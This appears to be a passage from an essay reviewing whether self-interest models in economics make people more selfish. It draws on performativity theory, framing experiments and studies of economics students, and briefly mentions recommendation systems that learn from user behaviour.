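# Whether assuming self-interest makes people more selfish, in economics and in AI that learns preferences

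## What self-interest models say and how a description can change behaviour

Economic models often assume that people act like Homo economicus, the textbook figure who chooses whatever brings the most personal material gain. Economists use this assumption because it is simple and gives definite predictions. Critics have long complained that it is inaccurate, and some also argue that teaching it, or designing institutions around it, makes people behave more selfishly.

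The charge that assuming self-interest makes people more selfish covers quite different situations. A lecturer tells first-year students that a rational person will not pay into a shared fund if others will pay instead. A nursery fines parents who arrive late, on the theory that they will be punctual only if lateness costs them money. An engineer trains a recommendation system to show people whatever they are likely to click on, though a click records only what appealed to one person at one moment, not how much that person cares about others. In each case someone has acted on the assumption that people are self-interested, or something close to it, and the question is whether the students, parents and users become more selfish as a result.

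### Three claims about self-interest

People in this dispute often confuse three claims. One is that people have consistent preferences, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Economists can then describe that person's choices with a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Preferences can be consistent whatever the person cares about. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to a hospital every year can be as consistent as a miser. In *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, Camerer and Fehr apply the word "preferences" to trade-offs among anything people value, including time and prestige, and use "social preferences" for how people rank different divisions of material payoffs between themselves and others. A utility function can also include other people's welfare,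 as Bicchieri and Sontuoso note in *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*.

The second claim is that people maximize their own material payoff and do not care what others get. This factual claim can be true of some people or settings and false of others.

The third claim is that people ought to behave this way, or at least that anyone who doesn't is a fool. No experiment can refute that, yet it may have the most influence outside universities. Biggs (2011) argues in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that theories move people to act when they mix description with an ideal, citing neoclassical economics and Marxism as his two examples. A student who hears that "the rational choice is to defect" can take this as a forecast or as advice.

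Only the second and third claims concern selfishness. An economist can accept the first, reject the other two and carry on using utility functions.

### Four games that measure selfishness

Researchers test the second claim with small games played for real money. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. In the payoffs below, the row player's amount comes first.

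| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Player defects** | 20, 0 | 5, 5 |

A selfish player defects whatever the other player does, because defecting yields 20 rather than 10 if the other cooperates, and 5 rather than 0 if the other defects. Two selfish players therefore get 5 each, when they could have had 10 each by cooperating.

A dislike of unequal outcomes can change the prediction. Suppose a player counts every point of difference between the two payoffs as a loss of 0.6 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting is worth 20 − 12 = 8 to her, less than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 0 − 12 = −12 and defecting is worth 5. Her preferences are consistent, and she is a conditional cooperator, a person who cooperates if she expects enough others to do so. Defection alone therefore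 doesn't show whether a player cares only about her own payoff or expects the other player to defect.

The dictator game removes that ambiguity. One player, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but many split the money evenly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*. Pollock's notes on the literature, *Experimental Games*, record that transfers fall almost to zero when the dictator may also take money from the other player. If so, some of the giving in the ordinary game reflects dictators' sense of what a decent person would do given the options, and it is less clear how much the giving reveals about generosity.

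In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say 10 points, and the responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest positive amount possible. A generous offer may come from fairness or from fear of rejection. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing offers with gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

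The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. For example, four players each start with 10 points, which they may keep or put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, so the self-interest model predicts that nobody contributes and everyone finishes with 10. If all four contribute everything, they finish with 20 each. A free rider who keeps all 10 points while the other three contribute everything finishes with 25, and the others finish with 15.

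### From a bank run to an options exchange

A description can help bring about the thing it describes. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) illustrated this with an imaginary solvent bank in 1932. Depositors believe a false rumour that the bank is insolvent and withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton described a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that leads to behaviour which makes the definition come true. He thought this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. The prophet then cites the outcome as proof that he was right all along, and Merton called the result a "reign of error".

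Merton's main subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs except strikebreaking. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers.

Biggs proposes testing for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. By this test, Merton's example of a solvent bank destroyed by a run is a rather poor guide to real banks. Historical studies of American bank failures in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Biggs sees scant evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks, though they could.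 A similar doubt applies to economics students who behave selfishly. They may have differed from other students before their first lecture (a selection effect), or the teaching may have changed them (a training effect).

The French sociologist Michel Callon made a much broader claim in 1998, writing that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions" (quoted in MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, 2006). Sociologists call this performativity, the power of a model or description to change the thing it describes. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that a person who says "I promise" is making a promise, not reporting one.

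Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, thinks the borrowing is a mistake. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, but an economist does not create selfish people by writing down a model containing Homo economicus. For that to happen, people have to learn about the model, revise their beliefs and perhaps their motives, and then act differently. Mäki accepts that economics may have authority as a norm, but that authority works through causes, which researchers have to trace. This seems right, and it makes the claim easier to test.

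MacKenzie sorts performativity into grades, which differ in how much they assert:

- Generic performativity means only that people in the economy use some piece of economics. A firm that consults a textbook model before it sets its bonuses qualifies.
- Effective performativity means that the use makes a difference to what happens.
- Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that the use makes the world more like the model. A self-fulfilling model belongs here.
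- Counterperformativity means that the use makes the world less like the model.

Critics have attacked both ends of this scale. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, observes that people enact every social practice, so the weakest kind of performativity applies to all of them and is not very interesting. Organizations and Markets' *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006) calls counterperformativity an ad hoc label for failed predictions. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, reserve the term for cases where using a model actively undermines the model's own postulates. The complaint would be fair if any failure counted, but anyone who alleges counterperformativity in their sense has to show that using the model caused the failure.

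MacKenzie's central example is option pricing. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a set price on or before a given date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son) published a theory of what an option should cost, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. Market prices fitted the theory poorly at first. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, a summary of the history, reports that call options were priced perhaps 30 to 40 percent above the model's values in early tests. By 1976–78 the fit was good, and by 1986 prices of options on share indices typically deviated from the model by less than 1 percent.

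Traders had helped to close the gap by using the model to find options that were cheap or expensive relative to one another. They bought the cheap ones and sold the expensive ones, which pushed prices towards the model's. Trading also became cheaper and faster, which made the theory's initially unrealistic assumptions more accurate. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded for these reasons, not because it had discovered existing price patterns.

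MacKenzie points out that the formula's fit deteriorated markedly after the stock market crash of October 1987 and did not recover, which counts against the view that the formula was correct from the start and traders were slow to learn it. The crash may have been a case of counterperformativity. Portfolio insurance, a technique for limiting losses on an investment, applied option theory and may have made the crash worse, though MacKenzie found it impossible to say by how much. He also does not think that just any formula would have succeeded. One that gave prices twice as high would have lost some of its users money, and they would have dropped it.

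The option model example applies only partly to selfishness. Traders had a profit motive to act on the model, and a few with enough capital could move the price that everyone then faced. A student who believes people are self-interested earns nothing by making her classmates fit that description. A model can make a population more selfish only by changing the behaviour of a great many people, most of whom gain nothing from its accuracy.

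Another of MacKenzie's observations applies better here. Economics can be built into procedures and machines as well as beliefs, so a model can have effects even when the people using the procedure doubt the model or have never heard of it. The nursery can change parents' behaviour without persuading them of any theory, and a recommendation system can do the same with its users. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) applies this idea to machine-learning models whose output changes the data they later learn from. Computer scientists study this loop mathematically as performative prediction.

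### Moving towards a model that stays false

In *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, Lowe (2018) asks whether the self-interest model has fulfilled itself if a course in economics makes people more selfish but turns nobody into Homo economicus. He discusses this question under the name "induced self-interest", starting with public goods experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published in 1981. Under a strict version of the selfish prediction, people contribute 0 percent of their resources. Most groups contributed 40 to 60 percent on average, and graduate students of economics contributed about 20 percent. The organizational scholars Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton later cited such findings to support their thesis that theories can create the behaviour they predict.

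Lowe imagines a simplified case in which an experimenter announces the prediction of zero to one group only, and this group contributes 20 percent while the uninformed participants contribute about 50. (Marwell and Ames made no such announcement, and their economists may have been different to begin with.) On an older philosophical definition, a prediction is self-fulfilling only if announcing it is enough to make it come true. The imagined case doesn't meet this definition, because the informed group still contributes 20 percent. A looser definition requires only that the announcement make the predicted outcome more probable. The announcement does so, but only very slightly, because the chance that every participant in both groups contributes nothing is tiny with or without it. Yet many social scientists regard induced self-interest as one of the clearest examples of a self-fulfilling prediction.

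Lowe's solution is to drop truth as the standard and ask how closely behaviour fits the model, compared with how closely it would have fitted if nobody had used the model. He calls this fit "conformation", a term he borrows from the philosopher Helen Longino, and it comes in degrees. In his example, the informed group has moved 30 of the 50 percentage points from ordinary behaviour to the prediction, which is a large effect even though the prediction is still false.

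Under this standard, defenders of economics cannot dismiss the charge by showing that economics students still give something, and believers in Homo economicus cannot cite the drop from 50 to 20 as evidence that people were selfish underneath. The standard is also rather permissive, since a shift of one percentage point would count as movement towards the model. Lowe leaves open how large a shift must be to be called self-fulfilment, so the size of each effect matters as much as its direction.

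People can also behave more as the model predicts without any change in their motives. The conditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma defects once she expects the other player to defect, even though she dislikes inequality as much as before.

### What a full case has to show

These arguments suggest four links in a complete case that assuming self-interest makes people more selfish.

1. Someone communicates the model or builds it into a rule, a contract or a machine. This is usually easy to show, and by itself it establishes only MacKenzie's weakest grade.
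2. Beliefs or motives change. This link separates changed people from changed circumstances. A fine alters what lateness costs, and a parent may respond to the new price without caring any less about the staff. A student may come to expect selfishness from others, or come to approve of it, and the two call for different remedies.
3. Behaviour moves towards the model, compared with what the same people would have done otherwise. A before-and-after difference is not enough, MacKenzie warns, because something else may have caused it. Random assignment is the best safeguard, and a comparison between economists and everyone else is a weak one.
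4. The change lasts or feeds back. It might persist after the course ends or the fine disappears. It might also spread, as when one person's defection teaches others to expect defection, or when a system learns from the selfish behaviour it has encouraged.

The fourth link cannot be assumed. In the classroom experiments that Biggs reviews, researchers picked pupils at random and led teachers to expect unusual promise from them. Under the most favourable conditions, those pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on later IQ tests, so that 63 percent of them beat the median of the comparison group. Other research that followed pupils over several years found that the effects of teachers' expectations tended to fade.

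## How expecting selfishness can produce it

A person can start to behave more selfishly because she expects others to be selfish, even if she cares about them as much as before. Economics could teach her to expect this, but so could a bad experience with a flatmate. Self-interest models predict that other people will behave selfishly, and someone who believes the prediction often has good reason to do the same.

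### A threshold of 5/7

The conditional cooperator in the earlier prisoner's dilemma felt a loss of 12 points when she took advantage of a cooperative partner. Defecting on a cooperator pays 20 points, so it was worth only 8 to her, while cooperating with one was worth 10. Mutual defection was worth 5. For simplicity, suppose now that she doesn't mind coming off worse than her partner, so cooperating with a defector is worth the 0 points it pays.

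She has to choose without knowing her partner's move. If p is the chance, in her own estimate, that her partner cooperates, her two options are worth:

- cooperating: 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- defecting: 8p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 3p

Cooperating is worth more when 10p exceeds 5 + 3p, which happens when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

With p at 0.8, cooperating is worth 8 and defecting 7.4, so she cooperates. Then a course, a newspaper or a cynical colleague persuades her that people mostly look after themselves, and p drops to 0.6. Cooperating is now worth 6 and defecting 6.8, so she defects. Taking advantage of a cooperator would still cause her 12 points of discomfort, but someone who saw only her moves would conclude that she had become more selfish.

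How much pessimism it takes to stop someone from cooperating depends on the person. If the loss is g points instead of 12, she cooperates only if p is above 5/(g − 5). That threshold is 1/2 for a loss of 15 and 1 for a loss of 10, so with a loss of 10 she has no reason to cooperate with anybody. If the loss is 12 but she also minds coming off worse, as in the earlier example, less pessimism is enough to stop her, and she cooperates only if p is above 17/19, or about 0.89.

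In a group, pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. Imagine 100 people who play in random pairs, 80 of them like the woman with the 5/7 threshold and 20 who always defect. If everyone expects about 80 percent of the others to cooperate, the 80 do cooperate, as expected, and the average player earns 9.8 points. If everyone expects 60 percent, nobody cooperates, everyone earns 5, and no one can see that 80 of the players would rather have cooperated. Since even 60 percent turned out to be too high, the players become more pessimistic and have even less reason to cooperate next time.

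Expecting selfishness is self-fulfilling only if many people share the expectation. If only one person expects the worst, she defects, finds that her partner cooperated, and has reason to think better of people. But her pessimism can survive if she never learns what her partner did, or if she meets the same partner again, who now expects the worst of her.

Conditional cooperators are common enough for the example to matter. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), experimenters in Zurich asked 188 people how much they would put into a public goods game for every possible average contribution by the others. Between 60 and 77 percent were conditional cooperators, depending on the version of the game. Cooperation also tends to decay much as it does in the example. According to Kurzban et al. (2001), contributions in repeated public goods games start at moderate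 levels and then fall, only partly because players become more familiar with the incentives. They cite the economist James Andreoni's suggestion that the rest of the fall comes from "frustrated attempts at kindness", as people who gave more than the average in one round give less in the next.

### Whether a false theory can make itself true

The organizational scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued in 2005 that economic theory makes people more self-interested on a large scale, even where the theory starts out false. They described three routes:

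- Institutional design. Managers who believe that employees work only for money build pay schemes and controls on that belief. Employees then respond to the schemes, and perhaps also to what the schemes reveal about their employer's opinion of them.
- Norms. People come to see self-interested behaviour as normal and appropriate, and act accordingly.
- Language. Economic words change how people understand a situation, and so what they think it calls for.

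Felin and Foss (2008), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, objected that objective reality and human nature limit which false theories can fulfil themselves. Economists have traditionally assumed that people are selfish and that they know everything relevant to their choices. If the discipline's influence were enough to make its assumptions true, people should have become omniscient, and they have not. Felin and Foss conclude that theories change the world mainly when they are true, or at least truer than the alternatives. They think option prices moved towards those given by the Black–Scholes formula because the formula's prices were closer to what options were really worth.

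Self-interest may be a real motive that economists noticed rather than created. The argument for this rests on research by the psychologist Lee Jussim and others, which suggests that expectations about other people predict behaviour mostly because the expectations are accurate. False ones have small effects, which fade as people learn more.

Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, replied that people cannot become omniscient by learning about omniscience, but they can decide to put profit ahead of other values. This seems to answer the objection, at least for behaviour that people can choose. They also pointed out that the option formula fitted prices badly when it first appeared.

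They also argued that a theory can be self-fulfilling even when people are neither irrational nor gullible. They cited a model by Kalai and Lehrer of an industry with only a few firms, which could keep prices high by limiting output. If each manager believes that the market is competitive, it is rational to produce as much as a competitive firm would. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, which is what the managers expected from a competitive market.

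The reply set its own conditions: people must know the theory and be able to act on it, someone must change social or physical arrangements to suit it, and the theory's supporters must have the power to make those changes. Requiring people to know the theory seems too strong, even for the reply's own argument, because an employee can respond to a bonus scheme without having heard of the theory behind it. *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds* (Felin and Foss, 2009) called the reply's view of theory and social reality "scientifically problematic".

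Much of the disagreement is about whether experience corrects false beliefs. Felin and Foss expect it to, just as depositors eventually learn whether their bank is sound. That is plausible when the fact doesn't depend on what people believe, or when a lone pessimist plays among cooperators. Experience doesn't correct the belief when all 100 players expect defection, because they then all defect and see what they expected. Since selfish and pessimistic players both defect, the players may go on believing that the others are selfish, though 80 of the 100 are not.

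Felin and Foss are still right that human nature sets limits. If all 100 players would cooperate no matter what they expected from others, no forecast would make them defect, and if all 100 were selfish, the forecast of defection would have been true from the start. But the conditional cooperators in the example also have a fixed nature, and they cooperate or defect depending on what they expect others to do. Showing that human nature is stable therefore doesn't show that beliefs about it are harmless, and experiments are needed to measure how much harm they do.

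### Miller's norm of self-interest

A self-interest model can do harm through beliefs only if people overestimate one another's selfishness. The psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found in 1998 that people readily do this. In one study, they asked students whether they would give blood with and without payment, and how many of their fellow students would. The students overestimated how much difference the money would make to the others. Some of the gap may exist because students exaggerated their own willingness to give blood unpaid. But Miller and Ratner found the same pattern in opinions. For example, people expected smokers and non-smokers to disagree about smoking restrictions more than they actually did.

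Miller argued in *The Norm of Self-Interest* (1999) that self-interest is also a standard people hold one another to. Miller and Ratner later found that people with no personal stake in a cause hesitate to act for it, partly because they expect others to react badly.

A norm like this could change either number in the prisoner's dilemma example. It lowers p if the conditional cooperator expects others to follow it. It lowers the loss of 12 if she decides that taking advantage of a cooperator is the sensible thing to do, and a fall from 12 to 10 is enough to stop her cooperating altogether. A smaller loss is a change in her motives, so learning that other people are nicer than she thought would not reverse it.

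These findings only partly support Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton. Miller and Ratner showed that ordinary people overestimate the power of self-interest, but not that people learned to do this from economists.

### One game with two names

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) ran the best-known test of the language route. Pairs of players played seven rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma, which the experimenters called the Wall Street Game for some and the Community Game for others. According to the review of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, cooperation among the 48 players was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name. Liberman and colleagues also had people predict how particular players would behave. These people badly underestimated the effect of the name, and players' reputations did not predict whether they would cooperate.

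Later experiments in the same review mostly found less:

| Experiment | Names | Players | Extra cooperation under the Community name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues, 2004 | Community, Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 points |
| Brandts and Schwieren, 2009 | Community, Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 points |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012 | Community, Stock Market | 448 | +18.5 points |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, 2015 | Community, Banker | 52 | −8.9 points |
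| Columbus and colleagues, 2020 | Community, Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 points |

Brandts and Schwieren used a public goods game, so their figure is a share of the money that players could contribute. The original effect is nearly twice as large as the one Ellingsen and colleagues found with more than nine times as many players. It is probably too high an estimate of a name's effect in a single round, although playing seven rounds with the same partner also gives a small early difference time to grow. The effect looks real in the prisoner's dilemma, which supports Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton's argument, but it is smaller and less reliable than the original result suggests.

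Comparing two loaded names also can't show which one changed people's behavior. If the Community name raises cooperation and the Wall Street name has no effect, the experiment is evidence that kindness can be encouraged, but little evidence that assuming selfishness does harm. Four experiments in the review compared a loaded name with a neutral description, and none found a difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance. The Zurich experimenters added a version called "Game". In a single round, the name made no detectable difference. Over ten rounds with changing partners, players gave an average of 11.2 points out of 20 in the Community Game, 8.3 in the plain Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. The Community average was clearly higher than the other two, but the difference between the plain and Wall Street versions could easily be chance.

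Even the Community result is less certain than the published tests suggest. Each name had only two sessions, and the players in a session influenced one another, so the 48 players are not 48 independent observations. The friendly name seems to have helped more than the market name hurt.

Ellingsen and colleagues also tested why the game's name matters. When both players move at once, each has to guess what the other will do, and the name can influence that guess. When one player moves first and the other sees the move, the second player has nothing to guess, and in this version the difference between the names disappeared. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues then ran three large experiments with the dictator game, where the recipient makes no move (*Do people care about social context?*, 2012). They found that the description of the game made no difference to what dictators gave.

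*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) supports the same explanation. In a repeated game where some players moved before others, contributions were, surprisingly, higher under the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. If a name works by changing people's expectations, people who associate different things with it will respond differently, which may be why the effect sometimes reverses. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues found that women were highly sensitive to the name and men were not (*Gender differences in social framing effects*, 2013).

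Felin and Foss can argue from these tests that a market word doesn't reduce people's concern for others, while Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton can argue that it still changes behaviour through people's expectations.

The Zurich results fit this account less well. In the first of the ten rounds, players expected almost the same contributions under both names, 11.0 points in the Community Game and 11.2 in the Wall Street Game, and their expectations diverged only later. The experimenters had also used separate choices about dividing money to measure how much each player cared about other people's payoffs. In the single-round game, this measure correlated with contributions at 0.64 under the Community name and only 0.21 under the Wall Street name. A name may therefore affect how far people act on their values, as well as what they expect. Because the study had so few players, this is only a lead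 for further research.

The evidence that subtler cues affect cooperation is weaker. In 2003 Kay and Ross had 56 people unscramble sentences containing either cooperative or competitive words and then consider a prisoner's dilemma. Those who had seen cooperative words expected more cooperation and were readier to cooperate themselves. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin repeated the experiment with 346 Argentine students (*Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2018) and found neither effect. Students expected 51 percent of others to cooperate after the cooperative words and 53 percent after the competitive ones. The replication was not exact, because Kay and Ross no longer had their original materials, but it had far more participants. Its result supports Felin and Foss, who doubt that incidental words can change people's behaviour. A game's name differs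 from such words because it gives players a reason to think that everyone else has heard it too.

Experience may change people more than words do. Peysakhovich and Rand had participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas under conditions that either supported cooperation or did not. In one-shot games afterwards, people from the cooperative environment were more generous, more trusting and more likely to punish selfishness. This supports the idea that the design of institutions can affect how selfish people are, and not only by changing their beliefs, since participants kept the habit of cooperating in games where the earlier conditions no longer applied. The experiment does not show how long the habit would last outside the laboratory.

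### What economics students expect of others

Economics students behave more selfishly than other students in many experiments. In *The games economists play*, Gerlach (2017) asked whether this is because they care less about fairness, have a different idea of what is fair, or expect less of other people.

Gerlach recruited 165 students at a British university (42 in economics, 60 in the arts and 63 in the sciences) to play a game with three roles. A proposer decides how much of £12 to offer a receiver. A judge, who has £7, can let the offer stand or pay £2 to overrule it and redivide the £12. Every student played all three roles. They first said what offer they expected as receivers, then made and explained their own offer, then judged an offer the experimenter had assigned at random. At the end they said what a fair offer would have been.

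| | Economics | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Offer expected from others | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Mentioned fairness when explaining their offer | 48% | 67% | 59% |
| Overruled offers they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

The economics students had much the same idea of a fair offer as everyone else, but they expected far less and offered far less. Gerlach estimates that their lower expectations account for about 53 percent of the difference in offers. This matches what we would expect from the conditional cooperator example, and it supports the view that beliefs about others can make people act selfishly while their standards stay the same.

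The evidence that economics students care as much about fairness as others do is weaker. Fewer of them mentioned it, and although the difference was not statistically significant once Gerlach allowed for gender, a group of 42 is too small to rule out a real one. The judges' decisions are harder to explain by beliefs, because a judge has already seen the offer and can correct it for £2, whatever anyone else does. In Ellingsen and colleagues' sequential game, the effect of the name disappeared once there was nothing left to guess, but here the gap between economics students and the rest stayed large. Gerlach's explanation is that people who doubt that others follow a rule feel less obliged to enforce it. A simpler explanation is that many economics students preferred the £2 to a fair division, which would be a difference in motives rather than beliefs.

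The students' expectations may also have followed from their choices. Economics students offered almost exactly what they expected to receive. They may have been matching the behaviour they expected from others, or they may have decided what to offer first and assumed that others would do the same. Gerlach asked for expectations before offers to guard against this, but concedes that students may have chosen their offers while reading the instructions. Bauer and Wolff (2018) asked people for their beliefs in different ways and found two distortions. Some questions led people to assume that others were like themselves, while other questions led them to report a belief that fitted the action they had chosen. Either would make Gerlach's 53 percent too high.

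## Whether economics courses make students more selfish

Gerlach's economics students expected less of other people than arts and science students did, but the experiment could not show whether they learned this at university or already had this view when they enrolled. Most careful attempts to separate the two explanations have found that teaching has little effect. However, a randomized experiment and one large study of a whole degree did find an effect, and both are hard to dismiss.

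### The gap between economics students and others

Discussions of this question usually start with Marwell and Ames, who found that economics graduate students contributed far less than others to a public good. All the non-economists said a fair contribution would be half or more, according to Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier*. Carter and Irons (1991) used the ultimatum game and found that economics students proposed to keep 13 percent more for themselves than other students did. *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018) reviews studies finding that economics students also give less to charity, defect more in the prisoner's dilemma and view greed more favorably.

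*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), makes the best-known case that economics teaching itself makes students more selfish. They quote the economist Gordon Tullock's estimate that the average human being is "about 95 percent selfish", and ask whether exposure to such a model changes how people behave.

One early field experiment pointed the other way. For *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left envelopes containing money in classrooms. People who found them in economics classes were more likely to post them to the addressee than people who found them in other classes. The finders didn't know they were being studied, so they weren't trying to please an experimenter or solve a game. But those who found envelopes in economics classes weren't necessarily economists.

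Yezer and colleagues also doubted the supposed mechanism, since students already know that people are often selfish and hearing it again shouldn't change them much. The economist Jack Hirshleifer went further in his own reply to Frank, Gilovich and Regan, complaining that economists take too benign a view of people because they dwell on the mutual benefits of exchange and neglect crime, war and politics.

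### Why a gap says little about teaching

Suppose that new economics students give away 40 percent of their money in a dictator game and other new students give 50 percent. Two years later the economics students give 35 percent and the others 47. Researchers who test only the older students see a gap of 12 points, but 10 of those points were there on the first day, which is a selection effect. Both groups also became less generous, the economics students by 5 points and the others by 3. The training effect is the difference between the two changes:

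(35 − 40) − (47 − 50) = −2 points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the economics students would have changed by the same 3 points as the other students if they had studied another subject. Marwell and Ames could not make this calculation because they tested graduate students who had both chosen economics and studied it for years.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan measured change by asking students in introductory economics and introductory astronomy about their honesty at the start and end of a term. Etzioni (2015) reports that by the end, 27.2 percent of the economics students were less likely to say they would return money they had found, compared with 10 percent of the astronomy students. The effect was larger in a microeconomics course taught by a game theorist than in a similar course whose lecturer had a Maoist and development orientation.

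These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Dzionek-Kozłowska, Malaczewska and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects May Include Selfishness?*, point out that Frank, Gilovich and Regan gave neither group sizes nor significance tests, and did not say how many students became more honest. If another 25 percent of the economics students had done so, the average would hardly have changed. The students also had to mark their forms with personal details such as a middle name, which is odd for a survey about honesty. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) notes that an economics course might make people more willing to admit selfish motives without changing what they do.

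Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen repeated the survey without names and with a scale from 0 to 100. They questioned 175 students in each of two economics courses and 130 each in psychology and biology, and found no significant differences. The two economics classes rated their likelihood of returning a wallet containing cash at 67 and 61 on average, and the biology students rated theirs at 70.5. A later survey at Kyoto University found that economics students gave less honest answers about themselves, but the students had just played a prisoner's dilemma, which may have made some of them think strategically.

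### Donation records and admission cut-offs

Students' real donations are better evidence than their answers about what they would do with a wallet. Frey and Meier (2005) studied donations at a university where students decide whether to contribute for the first time before their first economics lecture. Economics students already gave less at that point. If lectures on the prisoner's dilemma then taught them that it is "rational" not to contribute, the gap between them and other students should have widened as they progressed, but Frey and Meier found no evidence that it did.

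Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose used University of Washington records of donations and courses to follow the same students over time. Bauman describes the project in Stand-Up Economist's *My new paper with Elaina Rose on economics education*. Economics majors gave less than other students, but taking economics courses did not reduce their giving further. Students in other majors gave less after taking economics.

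If this difference is real, economics may change only people who are not already inclined towards it. Ifcher and Zarghamee suggest a less worrying explanation, which is that students from other departments who sign up for economics may be unusually receptive to its message. Donations are also an imperfect measure of selfishness, because a student whom an economics course leaves doubting that an organization's policies work may stop giving to it but still care about other people as much as before.

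Admission cut-offs come closer to assigning degrees at random. Where an exam score decides who gets into an economics programme, students just above the cut-off study economics and those just below it study something else. A difference of a mark or two is largely luck, so the two groups should have been about equally selfish beforehand. Chen, Lin and Wang used such cut-offs in China in 2021 and found no difference between economics students and others in trust, dictator and ultimatum games, according to *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025).

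This is strong evidence against a large training effect, though only for students near a cut-off. But if many of the students below the cut-off studied business or finance instead, the comparison would miss any effect that those subjects share with economics.

### A semester of microeconomics

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, tested the classroom directly. They recruited students from five classes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Four were courses in intermediate microeconomics, the course that exposes undergraduates most intensively to Homo economicus, and the fifth, "Nutrition and Metabolism", was the control. Of the 295 students enrolled, 207 completed the survey, as Girardi (2024) explains in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*

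Students took the survey online at the beginning and end of the semester. It included a dictator game with charities and a trust game, both for real money. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. Students also earned money for correctly guessing what others would do, so the researchers could measure how selfish students expected others to be as well as how selfish they were themselves.

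The researchers estimated the effect of the courses with this equation:

y = α + γ·Post + β·(Econ × Post) + u

Here y is a student's score on a trait such as generosity, and α is that student's starting level, which accounts for any selection effect. Post is 0 at the beginning of the semester and 1 at the end, so γ is the change common to all students. Econ is 1 for students in the economics classes and 0 for the others, so β is the extra change among economics students, and u is chance variation.

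For generosity, reciprocity and beliefs about others, β was close to zero. At the start of the semester, the economics students were slightly less generous and more inclined to reciprocate than the nutrition students, and these differences did not grow. Course content also made no difference, although two classes used conventional textbooks and another used a book with models of social preferences and experiments on behaviour.

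An estimate close to zero rules out a moderate effect only if it is precise. An earlier presentation of the study, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, charts the effects on the games but gives a standard error for only one outcome, support for restricting immigration. That support rose by 0.33 standard deviations among economics students relative to the control class, with a standard error of 0.13, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.58. With the same standard error, an estimate of exactly zero would have an interval from about −0.25 to 0.25.

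The games may well have been less precise than that, because the control class was small. In this earlier version it had 46 students, against 156 in economics. If r is the correlation between a student's two scores, the standard error in standard deviations is roughly

√(2(1 − r)) × √(1/156 + 1/46)

With r at 0.7 this gives 0.13, the same as for immigration. With r at 0.5, which seems plausible for choices in a game, it gives 0.17 and an interval of about a third of a standard deviation either way. The study is therefore evidence against a semester of microeconomics having a large effect, but it could have missed a modest one.

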